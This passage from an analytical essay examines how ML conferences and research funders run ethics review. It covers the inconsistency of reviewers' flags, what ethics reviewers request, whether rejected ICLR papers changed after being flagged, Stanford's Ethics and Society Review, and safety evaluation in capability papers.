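If both committees had flagged papers at random, each of the second committee's 22 papers would have had a 23 in 882 chance of being on the first committee's list. The expected overlap would be 22 × 23 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers. Random flagging would produce an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time, so the flags almost certainly reflect something about the papers.

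But the second committee flagged only three of the 23 papers the first had flagged, or 13%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 34%. Even at the top of that range, a second committee would miss about two-thirds of the papers the first had flagged. Whether a paper gets an ethics review therefore depends heavily on who reads it. Across the conference, only eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer.

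Some of the disagreement comes from mistaken flags. Both ethics reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% of the 202 papers that had two ethics reviews. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. But mistaken flags can't explain most of the disagreement. If a third of each committee's flags were mistaken, about 15 genuine flags would remain on each list, and an overlap of three would still be only 20%.

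Reviewers also missed real problems. Late in the 2021 process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, as well as papers on generating faces and voices. Luccioni and colleagues had to do the same in 2022. Keyword searching takes little effort and applies the same test to every author, so it should probably be routine, as Bengio and colleagues recommended. But it finds only problems that somebody has already listed, so it will miss new routes to misuse.

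Ethics reviewers were more consistent once a paper reached them. Two reviewers agreed on whether it had an ethical issue in about 74% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They disagreed more often, in about 35% of papers, on whether the authors had acknowledged the issue adequately, so an author who adds a paragraph about risk to avoid trouble can't be sure it will satisfy both reviewers.

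Other conferences have their chairs screen the flags before any full ethics review. At the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reviewers flagged 391 papers and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The reviews that went ahead found major issues in 27 papers and led to four recommendations to reject. Screening keeps ethics reviewers from spending time on mistaken flags, but it can't catch problems in papers that nobody flagged.

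### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers, and categorized each one by what the reviewer recommended. A review could fall into several categories.

| Recommendation | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Add material to the paper | 64 | 66.7% |
| Identify or discuss an ethical issue | 49 | 51% |
| Take a step towards mitigation | 26 | 27.1% |
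| Remove material from the paper | 6 | 6.3% |

Ethics reviewers mostly asked for more text. One told researchers whose paper had no impact statement that they could add a discussion to the conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper". Another wrote that the researchers did not have to fix two ethical concerns, but should be able to explain how these affected their view of the model's value.

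The requests to remove material went further. One reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive, or replacing them with something less fraught. Another asked a team to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had withdrawn. A third objected to an example of an attack. A fourth raised only a matter of wording, pointing out that a dating scenario did not need to specify anyone's gender.

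The 27.1% for mitigation also overstates how often reviewers wanted different research, because Liu and colleagues included requests to write about mitigation. One such request concerned a paper that demonstrated a privacy attack. The reviewer would have preferred the paper to present a defence as well, but was willing to accept a fuller discussion of possible protections. Other requests were for new evidence. One reviewer wanted a team whose method reconstructed images of faces to report how well it worked for different kinds of people, instead of only on average or on selected examples. That would be a safety evaluation, since it would show whether the method fails some groups more than others. Bengio and colleagues confirm that some ethics reviewers recommended additional experiments, a different dataset or limits on distribution, but they don't say how many.

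Asking for text is understandable because the research is finished, the authors have little time, and many of the problems are not specific to one paper. In 14 of the 96 reviews, the ethics reviewer described the issue as part of a wider problem in the field, and some used this to argue against rejection. One said that a single set of authors should not have to answer for the use of an established dataset. Authors often made the same argument in their impact statements, and it has the same weakness here. Another ethics reviewer was less forgiving when a team answered a complaint about how much data its method needed by saying that other methods were no better.

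These reviews may not be typical. NeurIPS published them for accepted papers and for the few rejected papers whose authors agreed, so Liu and colleagues could not see the reviews of 215 other papers. A similar study of recent years would be even harder, because NeurIPS now publishes an accepted paper's ethics reviews only if its authors choose to release them. Authors are presumably less likely to release a damning review.

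### How authors replied

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and every reply showed some openness to the reviewer's suggestions. Across all 452 ethics reviews that year, including those of papers NeurIPS rejected, authors replied to 31%. Authors could already see their technical scores when the ethics reviews arrived, so those with good scores had a strong reason to be agreeable and those with bad scores had little reason to reply.

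In many replies, authors promised changes but also defended their work. They described its benefits in 15 of the 56 replies. In 12 they limited its scope, for example by saying they hoped other researchers would use their model but did not want it used in a product. In 11 they corrected something the reviewer had written. One team accused of ignoring possible harms disputed this, then promised to expand its discussion to cover surveillance and social robots.

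The researchers who had used Tiny Images agreed to replace it, saying they had chosen it "simply because" an earlier conference paper had. This suggests they followed precedent without knowing about, or considering, the dataset's history. A five-minute conversation at the start of the project might have had the same effect as the ethics review, but evidently nobody had one. After the reviewer's comment, the researchers committed to changing the research as well as the text.

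Liu and colleagues coded what authors said they would do, but did not report whether the final papers included the promised changes. Someone could check this, at least for the 50 papers in their study, by comparing each promise with the published version.

### Why conditional acceptance is different

After an ordinary acceptance, authors prepare the final version themselves, and no one has to confirm that they made the changes they promised the ethics reviewers. A conditional acceptance becomes final only after someone has checked those changes. In 2020, the area chair examined the final version of each of the seven conditionally accepted papers. Liu and colleagues identify conditional acceptance as the only case in which NeurIPS verifies the recommended changes before it accepts a paper. Once acceptance is final, the conference can no longer withhold it to enforce the changes.

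In 2020, some authors only had to revise their broader impact section, but others had to change the work itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. The chairs didn't say how many papers fell into each group. The dataset removals are unusually good evidence that a conference changed the research, because the chairs made acceptance conditional on them.

All eight conditionally accepted papers in 2021 met their conditions, which might mean that the threat of rejection worked or that the conditions were easy. The single rejection that year suggests that difficulty mattered, because the chairs rejected the paper after concluding that its authors could not realistically complete the necessary mitigations before the final version was due. Conditional acceptance is therefore suited to problems that a team can fix in a few weeks. A team might be able to replace a withdrawn dataset and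 rerun its experiments in that time, but it couldn't get consent from thousands of people whose photographs it had already collected.

At the 2021 meeting of the North American chapter of the ACL (NAACL), a language-processing conference, the ethics chairs recommended conditional acceptance for 15 papers across three tracks (NAACL, 2021). They warned that any paper that had not met its conditions by the final deadline would not appear at the conference. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) records seven conditional acceptances in the main track, of which six became final and one became a rejection. The warning was therefore credible, but most of the conditions asked authors to clarify how they had treated human participants, what their ethics boards had approved, and whether they had followed the terms of service of the websites their data came from. These answers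 help readers judge the research, but they don't change it unless authors redo part of the work to avoid giving an embarrassing answer.

An area chair can only verify what is in the paper. If a condition concerns access to a model or dataset, the chair can confirm that the authors describe a restriction, but not that they will still enforce it a year later.

### Education or enforcement

NeurIPS could reject or impose conditions on more papers on ethical grounds, but its chairs have generally not wanted to. Bengio and colleagues wrote that ethics reviews at this early stage were meant to prompt reflection and to be "educational, not prohibitive". In 2026, NeurIPS still described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and said it had invited revised resubmissions of the few papers it rejected.

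The chairs give several reasons for educating authors rather than punishing them. Luccioni and colleagues point out that laws and ethical standards differ between countries, and that many researchers have no access to a university ethics board. The NAACL chairs thought it made little sense to sort papers into ethical and unethical ones, and considered a punitive process counter-productive. Education can also spread beyond the conference. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, this may matter more than anything NeurIPS did to individual papers, because an internal review can stop a project before it starts. But Luccioni and colleagues give no details, and the organisations might have done so anyway.

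The duplicate-review experiment probably offers a better argument for leniency. If flags often led to rejection, authors could fairly complain that another committee would not have flagged 20 of those 23 papers. Harsher penalties might also make authors less candid, since describing a route to misuse would become riskier.

One argument against purely advisory ethics review is that it works only on people who want to learn, and in 2021 more than two-thirds of ethics reviews got no reply. A team that ignores the advice faces no penalty unless the chairs step in. Ethics reviewers are inconsistent, but so are reviewers judging technical merit, and conferences still reject most submissions on that basis every year.

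Machine learning conferences are also willing to punish authors when a rule is clear. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers linked to those papers had broken its rules on using language models. NeurIPS is known to have rejected six papers on ethics grounds in 2020 and 2021, including one in the datasets track. A forbidden use of a language model is much easier to define than an unacceptable risk to society, so ICML's approach would not work for most ethical questions, but it could work for a few, such as the use of withdrawn datasets.

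An easier option, between education and rejection, is to check more of the promises authors make. Most authors who replied in Liu and colleagues' study had already agreed to change something. The chairs could ask authors to list their changes when they submit the final version, and have an area chair look at the list. This would take some work, but nobody would have to settle whether a paper was unethical.

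### What happened when security conferences were stricter

Computer security offers some evidence on enforcement. Hantke and colleagues studied the field's four leading conferences, using 99 calls for papers and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. All four conferences reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Three have research ethics committees, which only make recommendations, as the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS do.

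Two of the conferences set up their committees in 2022, partly in response to a scandal the year before, when one of them accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without its maintainers' consent. Any harm was already done by the time anyone reviewed the paper. In an earlier case, which Prunkl and colleagues also discuss, the networking conference SIGCOMM compromised. In 2015 it published a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge, but put a statement about the ethical controversy at the top. Some of Hantke's interviewees saw such statements as a warning to other researchers, while others thought they set a bad precedent and noted that the preprint usually circulates without the statement.

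Interviewees broadly supported conferences' right to reject papers on ethical grounds. A former program chair argued that if conferences never use it, people inclined to act unethically have no incentive to behave. Most interviewees also saw rejection as a last resort, to be used after authors have had a chance to respond. Rejected authors can submit elsewhere, and one interviewee had seen a paper appear at one of the four conferences after another had rejected it on ethical grounds.

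USENIX Security took the harshest measure by rejecting papers that lacked its mandatory ethics section. Unlike NeurIPS since 2021, it gave authors an extra page for the section. More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections help them reflect on their research, and one said they had thought more about ethics than for any other conference. But two junior researchers described copying standard wording from other papers or using a language model, and a program chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement.

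This is decent evidence that a strict rule gets authors to write an ethics section and gets some of them to think about ethics. Hantke and colleagues did not measure whether the research became safer, and people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. The rule also excluded harmless studies that lacked an ethics section, while harmful studies with a fluent one could still reach review. Conditional acceptance is slower and applies to far fewer papers, but chairs can use it to address the specific problem in a paper.

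Three of the junior interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee while still planning their research. At least four senior ones thought there were too few people to provide this. Two said that a conference had once offered such a service but dropped it because hardly anyone used it. One reason they gave for the low use was that researchers whose projects most need advice may not realise they have an ethical problem.

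## Whether authors change the research itself

Conditional acceptance doesn't apply to papers that a conference rejects, and most papers that reviewers flag are rejected. Their authors can take the project elsewhere, and the people who raised the concern have no further say. Nishi and colleagues tracked flagged projects that ICLR had rejected through to later public versions. Theirs appears to be the only study to measure whether a flag changes the research after rejection.

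### From 47,893 submissions to 446 resubmissions

Nishi and colleagues chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews after making its decisions. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and searched the reviews for a ticked "Flag for ethics review" box. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, none from 2021 because that year's public data did not include flags. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, which was 44% of the total.

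Of these papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. To find later versions, the researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of each title, author surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They used all three because authors often change the title, abstract, co-authors or scope between versions. The search produced 6,618 candidates, which the researchers narrowed to the 601 best matches. They read each match alongside the ICLR submission and kept the 446 that were the same project, or 24% of the 1,857.

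For each resubmission, they located the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and recorded what had changed.

| Change relevant to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Of the 446 teams, 76 (17%) changed the research. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 21%, so chance is a minor concern compared with the problems discussed below. Some teams added safety evaluations or leakage checks. Others introduced consent or ethics board review, removed identifying details, or changed how people could access their data.

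Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. Some cases must have been hard to classify. For example, if only the second version of a paper mentions that participants gave consent, the team may have started asking for it or may have asked all along. When Nishi and colleagues read 25 of the review histories in full, they classed six as "pre-existing practices", presumably because the authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted.

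### What authors promised in the rebuttal

Nishi and colleagues picked the 25 histories to cover a range of outcomes and concerns, so the sample can't be used to estimate rates. In these histories, authors often answered ethical criticism at length during the rebuttal, and some made partial concessions that were missing from the later version. The researchers conclude that authors concede points while reviewers can still raise their scores, and drop the concessions once the paper has been rejected.

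They do not say how many of the 25 teams did this, and some may have had a more innocent reason. Authors who move to a conference with a different page limit and different reviewers will look for things to cut, and a paragraph that none of the new reviewers asked for is an obvious choice. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary of the promises that NeurIPS authors made to ethics reviewers in 2021, before the final decisions.

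Authors also had little to gain from focusing on ethics. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the rest discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or a 5. A team trying to get that paper accepted elsewhere would sensibly have worked on the technical complaints. Several teams treated the ethical concern as a disagreement about the conventions of their field, or about how much background a paper should provide.

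Only three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview. One described later versions as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and had lost patience with reviewers who repeated objections to text the team had already revised. Another had cut the part of the work that reviewers focused on, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. This author thought several concerns were fair but that the central one was "really about my presentation". The third, who compared peer review to a coin flip, had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged.

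### Whether 17% is high or low

Flags probably changed fewer than 17% of the projects that Nishi and colleagues traced. Researchers revise rejected papers anyway, and some would have added a safety evaluation or restricted access to their data without a flag. The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so we can't tell how many. If, hypothetically, 10% of similar unflagged papers had changed in the same ways, the flags would account for only seven of the 17 percentage points. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two versions of a paper shows what changed but not why.

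Researchers could build a comparison group from the same data. If ICLR reviewers are about as inconsistent as those in the NeurIPS experiment with duplicate committees, many rejected ICLR papers must have had similar problems that no reviewer flagged. Ethics specialists could read a sample of rejected papers without knowing which were flagged, select those with a real problem, and check whether the flagged projects changed more often than the others. Nishi and colleagues have released their code for finding resubmissions, so most of the work would be reading the papers.

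However, 17% is probably too low an estimate of how often authors respond well to criticism, because some flags are mistaken and may call for no change. If about 35% of these flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2021, about 290 of the 446 resubmissions would have had a real problem, and the 76 changes would amount to 26% of those.

Some real problems also need only better wording. A reviewer who complains that a paper doesn't mention an obvious misuse may want only a new paragraph. Nishi and colleagues were right not to count such an addition as a change to the research, but some of the 153 teams that mainly changed the wording had therefore done what the reviewer asked.

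### The 1,411 papers that nobody traced

The 17% covers only the projects that the researchers found again. Nobody knows how many of the other 1,411 changed. If none did, the share of all 1,857 projects that changed is 76 ÷ 1,857, or 4%. If all of them did, it is (76 + 1,411) ÷ 1,857, or 80%.

Neither extreme is likely. For even half of the 1,857 to have changed, about 60% of the untraced projects would have had to change, more than three times the rate among those the researchers traced. That would be surprising, but there are two reasons to think the untraced projects did change more often.

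First, some teams may have abandoned their projects because of the flag. A team that drops a dangerous system after a reviewer objects has responded more strongly than any of the 76, but leaves no second version to compare with the first. Second, Nishi and colleagues ranked possible matches by how similar the titles, authors and abstracts were. A team that redesigned its project in response to a flag would probably have rewritten the title and abstract too, making the new version harder to find.

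Most of the untraced projects were probably not abandoned, though. Authors rejected from ICLR 2026 made up a large share of the total, and they had less than a year to publish a new version before the study came out. Rejected work also tends to be published eventually. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* cites research showing that other journals had published 71.7% of a radiation oncology journal's rejected manuscripts within about four years. At that rate, roughly 1,330 of the 1,857 ICLR projects would be published and 530 would not. The rate may be different in machine learning, and authors give up on papers for many reasons besides ethics, such as a competitor publishing first.

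The obvious way to narrow the range is to take a random sample of untraced papers and ask their authors what they did next. But only three in 25 agreed to be interviewed, and a similar response rate would not narrow it much.

### From ICLR flags to NeurIPS and ICML statements

A flag is a stronger prompt than an impact statement, because someone else has pointed to a problem in a particular paper. If only about one in six of the traced teams changed the research after a flag, writing an impact statement seems unlikely to lead a larger share to do so. Only 2.2% of the 2021 NeurIPS statements that Liu and colleagues read described a mitigation the authors had carried out, which is consistent with this. But reviewers had not objected to most of those papers, so there may have been less to fix.

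But statements have an advantage over flags because authors write them before anyone reviews the paper. Someone who notices a risk while drafting the statement can fix it before submitting. Nishi and colleagues would miss this because their comparison starts with the submitted version. A statement requirement also applies to every paper, while reviewers flagged only about one in 20 of the ICLR submissions. A requirement that changed 2% of all papers would therefore affect more research than flags that changed 17% of the flagged ones.

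The rate after rejection may well differ at NeurIPS and ICML. ICLR leaves rejected papers and their flags online, which puts pressure on teams because anyone can see whether they ignored a concern. NeurIPS and ICML do so only if the authors agree, which removes that pressure. But since 2021 NeurIPS has sent flagged papers to ethics specialists, whose advice may be more persuasive than a technical reviewer's comment. Nishi and colleagues do not separate the ICLR papers that received a full ethics review from those that only had a flag.

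They also leave out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Authors whose papers are accepted have to prepare a final version while the conference can still hold them to their promises, so they may have made more changes. Nishi and colleagues expect the same incentives at other conferences but say the rates may differ.

### Whether conferences ask too late

Nishi and colleagues think timing is part of the trouble, and conferences do ask about broader impacts too late to affect which problem a team works on.

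Timing is a less convincing explanation for why so few teams add a test or restrict a release. After a rejection, teams usually have weeks or months before the next deadline, and some use the time for expensive work. One of the three interviewees recruited 5,000 participants after being rejected. Of the 76 teams that changed their research, 62 changed methods, such as their data or experiments. So teams can often change a finished project, but many may see no reward for doing so on ethical grounds.

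If timing were the main obstacle, asking the same questions at the planning stage should make much more difference. Stanford University has tried this.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the scheme in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Since 2020, researchers who want a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They must describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, state general principles for reducing those risks, and explain how their design follows those principles. Bernstein and colleagues added the part about design after early applicants named possible harms and then argued that these harms were unlikely.

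HAI first judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from departments such as philosophy, medicine and sociology. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from the same broad field and one with a different perspective. They send comments to all the applicants. If the panel is worried about a project, it asks the researchers to reply, and the exchange can take several rounds. The panel can recommend that HAI refuse the grant, but HAI decides. HAI releases no money until the process is over.

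In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for replies on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. This is a reason to have someone else read the statement, no matter when the researchers write it.

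The commitments varied in substance. One team was building AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel worried that the software might concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to test whether the system worked for different groups, to consult experts on educational equity throughout, and to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. Another team, working on sensors that detect stress at work, had recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. After meeting with one of the panel's chairs, it promised to protect its data and to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. The panel accepted the promise about papers, though it is closer to a change in wording than in the research.

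### How many projects the Stanford review influenced

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received answers from 26 people on 23 of the 35 projects. Fifteen of them (58%) agreed that the process had influenced their project's design, though five agreed only somewhat. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the 12 projects that did not respond had each given one negative answer, the share would have been about 40%.

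The Stanford researchers were reporting their own impressions, while Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers, so comparing this 58% with the 17% at ICLR doesn't show that asking early works better. The Stanford interviews allow a fairer comparison. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, only four could name a concrete part of the research they had changed, and six more said it was too early but expected some influence. Four out of 16 is 25%, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 52%, so the true share could be lower than at ICLR.

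Two of the four described major changes. One, who studied well-being in buildings, talked about making privacy the main research question. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a changed question, although the researcher said only that "we might flip our whole research approach". The other two changes concerned how a team worked with local experts and how a project handled privacy and possible misuse.

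The survey has other weaknesses, most of which Bernstein and colleagues point out. They did not measure what researchers thought or did before the review, and they had no comparison group. A few applicants had chosen this grant because of the ethics process, so they were probably more receptive to it than most. Researchers may also have been polite about a scheme run by colleagues at their own university, although the interviewers came from outside both the scheme and the grant programme.

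Even if the review did change many projects, earlier timing might not be the reason. The researchers also had more money at stake, more expert readers and more chance to discuss the comments than NeurIPS authors writing impact statements in 2020. One engineer said that knowing a panel would read the statement made the team spend two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology, because they didn't want to be embarrassed. The vast majority of NeurIPS authors spent about two hours at most on their statements, so having a reader may have mattered more than having extra time.

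Four of the six survey respondents whom the panel had asked to reply said the process had influenced their design, as did 11 of the 20 who had only written a statement and received comments. The numbers are too small to show a difference between the groups, but they suggest that much of the influence does not depend on a long exchange. Even a review before funding can come too late to change a project. One interviewee thought the panel's comments could have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

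### Later results from Stanford

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. The letter contains no newer survey and no count of projects that changed. It lists the most common risks as bias, which came up in 80% of the HAI projects, deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). By comparison, the word "malicious" appeared in no more than 6% of the 2020 NeurIPS papers. Stanford's higher figure for misuse partly reflects the panel's comments and a template that prompts researchers about misuse, and people may also have worried more about it by 2024.

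In one case in the letter, a team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and saw from the examples in the template that somebody could use it to find poisons. The team committed to publicising the tool's proper uses and monitoring how people used it. The panel wanted more, and the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists. They decided that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help. This led the review's staff to develop a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine. An impact statement at a conference could have disclosed the same risk, but probably after the team had built the algorithm.

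Nobody appears to have checked how many of the Stanford commitments researchers kept. The organisers had planned to ask about them in grant holders' annual reports, and they already code every proposal by the mitigations it contains. Someone could compare those mitigations with the resulting papers, much as Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper. Until then, the Stanford results are mainly evidence about what researchers plan to do, and the ICLR rebuttals show that they don't always follow through.

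### Grant criteria and institutional review boards

Other funders have asked applicants about social effects for decades, with little sign that asking early is enough to change the research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, criteria that the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) dates to a review in 1995–97. Applicants write about broader impacts before the research begins, and can in principle lose the grant over a bad answer. But the criterion is about benefits, and Prunkl and colleagues point out that applicants to such funders have little incentive to mention possible harms.

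The broader impacts criterion also seems to carry less weight than intellectual merit. In a staff survey by the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF policy, 61% said they gave more weight to merit and 5% to broader impacts. Almost all (96%) found it clear how to assess merit, compared with 53% for broader impacts. Stanford HAI had suggested adding harms to the criterion, with extra reviewers to assess them. The Board has instead recommended renaming it "Societal Benefits", which would make harms look even less relevant.

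Prunkl and colleagues recount that a British research council required nanoscientists applying for grants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few wrote about the environment, none wrote about future effects on society, and most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety. The nanoscientists later said they had felt "out of their depth" and had lacked guidance. Applicants who engaged with larger risks had involved specialists from other fields. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the timing argument, because these researchers were asked about harm before they started and still wrote little of use.

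Institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics boards at US universities, must approve a study's plan before researchers can begin collecting data from people. But the boards are barred from weighing effects on society, and they often regard projects about algorithms as outside their remit. Applicants to the Stanford scheme often confused its review with IRB review, and 14 of the 35 seed statements covered matters that belong to an IRB.

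It is also unclear how well IRBs work. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that there is still no strong evidence that complying with the boards protects participants. The group includes several of the people behind the Stanford review, so it has an interest in that alternative, but Prunkl and colleagues also describe mixed opinions and large differences between boards' decisions, even though surveys suggest that researchers generally consider the boards necessary. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) complain that early review has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and they want reviewers to look at research afterwards as well. On that view, conferences are well placed to check what researchers did, but it would be a mistake to rely on them alone.

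### Remedies and what they would cost

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that flags follow a paper to the next conference. Authors would confidentially disclose any earlier flag, its category, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern, while the new technical reviewers would learn nothing about the earlier scores, reviews or venue. This would give authors a reason to address the concern after a rejection, when they currently have the least reason to do so.

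The drawback is that mistaken flags would follow authors too. The new ethics reviewer would not be bound by the old verdict, so a team with a good answer should lose only some time if the reviewer is competent. The system would also depend on authors' honesty. Other conferences could check ICLR's flags, which are public, but NeurIPS and ICML would have to share confidential records. Ethics reviewers would have more work as well. If ICLR rejected the usual three-quarters of its 1,100 flagged papers in 2026, about 800 could arrive at other conferences with a flag attached, and NeurIPS had trouble finding enough ethics reviewers for 958 flagged papers in 2024. Even so, this remedy would probably take the least work of any for the gap that the ICLR study exposed, because it focuses on papers that someone has already raised a concern about.

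Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper. This would take far more work. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, and two readers for each plan, as at Stanford, would mean about 61,000 readings, or 96 for each of the 641 ethics reviewers NeurIPS listed in 2025. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a first check by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that need faculty attention, which would still leave 48 per reviewer. Many machine learning projects also change direction after a few weeks, so a team could submit a harmless plan and end up building something else. Researchers might also be reluctant to reveal an idea to possible competitors so early.

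Their third suggestion, matching ethics reviewers more closely to subjects, would presumably make authors take criticism more seriously, but it would leave fewer reviewers available for each paper.

Funders are better placed to review plans because they already read proposals and handle fewer of them. The European Union has done this on a large scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to its research programme filled in an ethics checklist. Staff or outside experts then screened the proposals in line for funding and examined the difficult ones in more depth. According to Waeiss and colleagues, the European Research Council can write the promised mitigations into the grant contract in complex cases. The funder can then enforce the promise after the review has ended, which addresses the weakness of both conference rebuttals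 and the Stanford commitments.

These reviews delay grants and take a lot of expert time. The Stanford panel's exchanges with researchers take one or two weeks, and Waeiss and colleagues worry that a larger scheme would become a perfunctory checklist. They suggest extra grant money for teams whose mitigations are expensive, and credit for ethical conduct in promotion decisions. These rewards would address the incentive problem more directly than another form, though someone would have to judge which researchers deserved them.

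Giving a panel power over funding is also contentious. Of the 26 Stanford respondents, 20 agreed that the panel should be able to reject proposals, but some engineers feared that it would block research because of what might happen. One argued that ethical concerns about a result can make the question more important to study. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers remain free to seek money elsewhere, which is true under a single university's scheme but would be a weaker defense if every funder adopted the same rules.

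Grant reviews would also not cover research that companies pay for themselves, which includes much of the work on the most capable AI systems. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require a similar review before granting resources such as new staff or interns. A conference can't impose such a review, but a company that adopted one could stop a project before there was a paper to flag.

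## Whether capability papers include more safety evaluation

A conference could require safety tests when a company submits a paper about a more capable system, but neither NeurIPS nor ICML does. Both ask authors to discuss risks, and NeurIPS also asks for safeguards when authors release a model that people could easily misuse. Authors can do all of this without running any safety tests, so if capability papers now include more safety evaluations, the rules are not the obvious explanation.

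### What the rules ask of a more capable system

When Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced the NeurIPS checklist, they wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the weaknesses and possible harms of their work, and documentation is still the minimum expected of them.

Two questions in the NeurIPS checklist deal with harm from a new system. For the question on broader impacts, NeurIPS tells authors to consider harm from technology that works as intended, gives wrong results, or is misused. Authors who improve generative models might mention deepfakes, for example, but those who present a generic method for training neural networks need not. Authors who identify a harm "could also discuss" ways to reduce it, such as restricting access to the model.

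The other question, as printed in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), requires authors to say whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. They should release high-risk models with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use", such as usage guidelines, limits on access or safety filters. NeurIPS adds that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers don't need them, but it encourages authors to "make a best faith effort".

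The 2026 NeurIPS Code of Ethics has almost the same sentence about safeguards. On security risks, it tells researchers to take concrete steps to "recommend or implement" protections, so a recommendation is enough. The passage on bias comes closest to requiring a test. Researchers should consider any biases they suspect in their models or datasets and "inspect these" to see whether they encode or worsen bias, for example against people of one race. Comparing error rates between groups would be a natural way to do this, but the passage does not tell researchers to report the result.

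Researchers can add a safeguard without doing a safety evaluation. The team with the voice-copying system, for instance, could install a filter without measuring how often it fails. NeurIPS is much stricter about ordinary results. The checklist has a separate question on error bars and significance tests, and the guidelines tell authors to explain how they calculated them.

Some papers answer the questions about harm in a few words. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) states that it discusses its impact and "has no such risk" that would call for safeguards. *Rectified-CFG++ for Flow Based Models* (2025), a paper on generative models, answers "yes" on safeguards and refers readers to an appendix. These answers may all be accurate, but they don't show whether anyone ran a test, so counting "yes" answers would not measure safety evaluation.

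Reviewers can demand more. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook's examples of clear ethics concerns include "a paper that fails to discuss dual-use implications", where dual use means that people can use the same method to help or to harm. The handbook allows either revision or rejection in such cases. This seems stricter than the checklist's assurance that a "no" is typically not a reason for rejection, but authors can still resolve the concern by adding a discussion. If a paper goes to ethics review, NeurIPS asks the ethics reviewers whether the authors "have done enough to mitigate" the risks. Their review could lead to a request for a test, as it did for the 2021 paper on reconstructing faces.

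ICML relies on the impact statement and on reviewers' flags. The 2026 review form, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, makes flagging optional and includes inappropriate applications as a flag category.

### The GPT-3 paper

The GPT-3 paper, a capability paper that included a real safety evaluation, looks like the requirement's best result among the 2020 papers. Its impact statement was 4,337 words long, about 26 times the average that Ashurst and colleagues found. The researchers tested the model on 388 occupations and found that it was more likely to follow 83% of them with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. They also examined which words it associated with different races and religions. In the preprint, they named the people who had assessed the threat of malicious use and analysed fairness.

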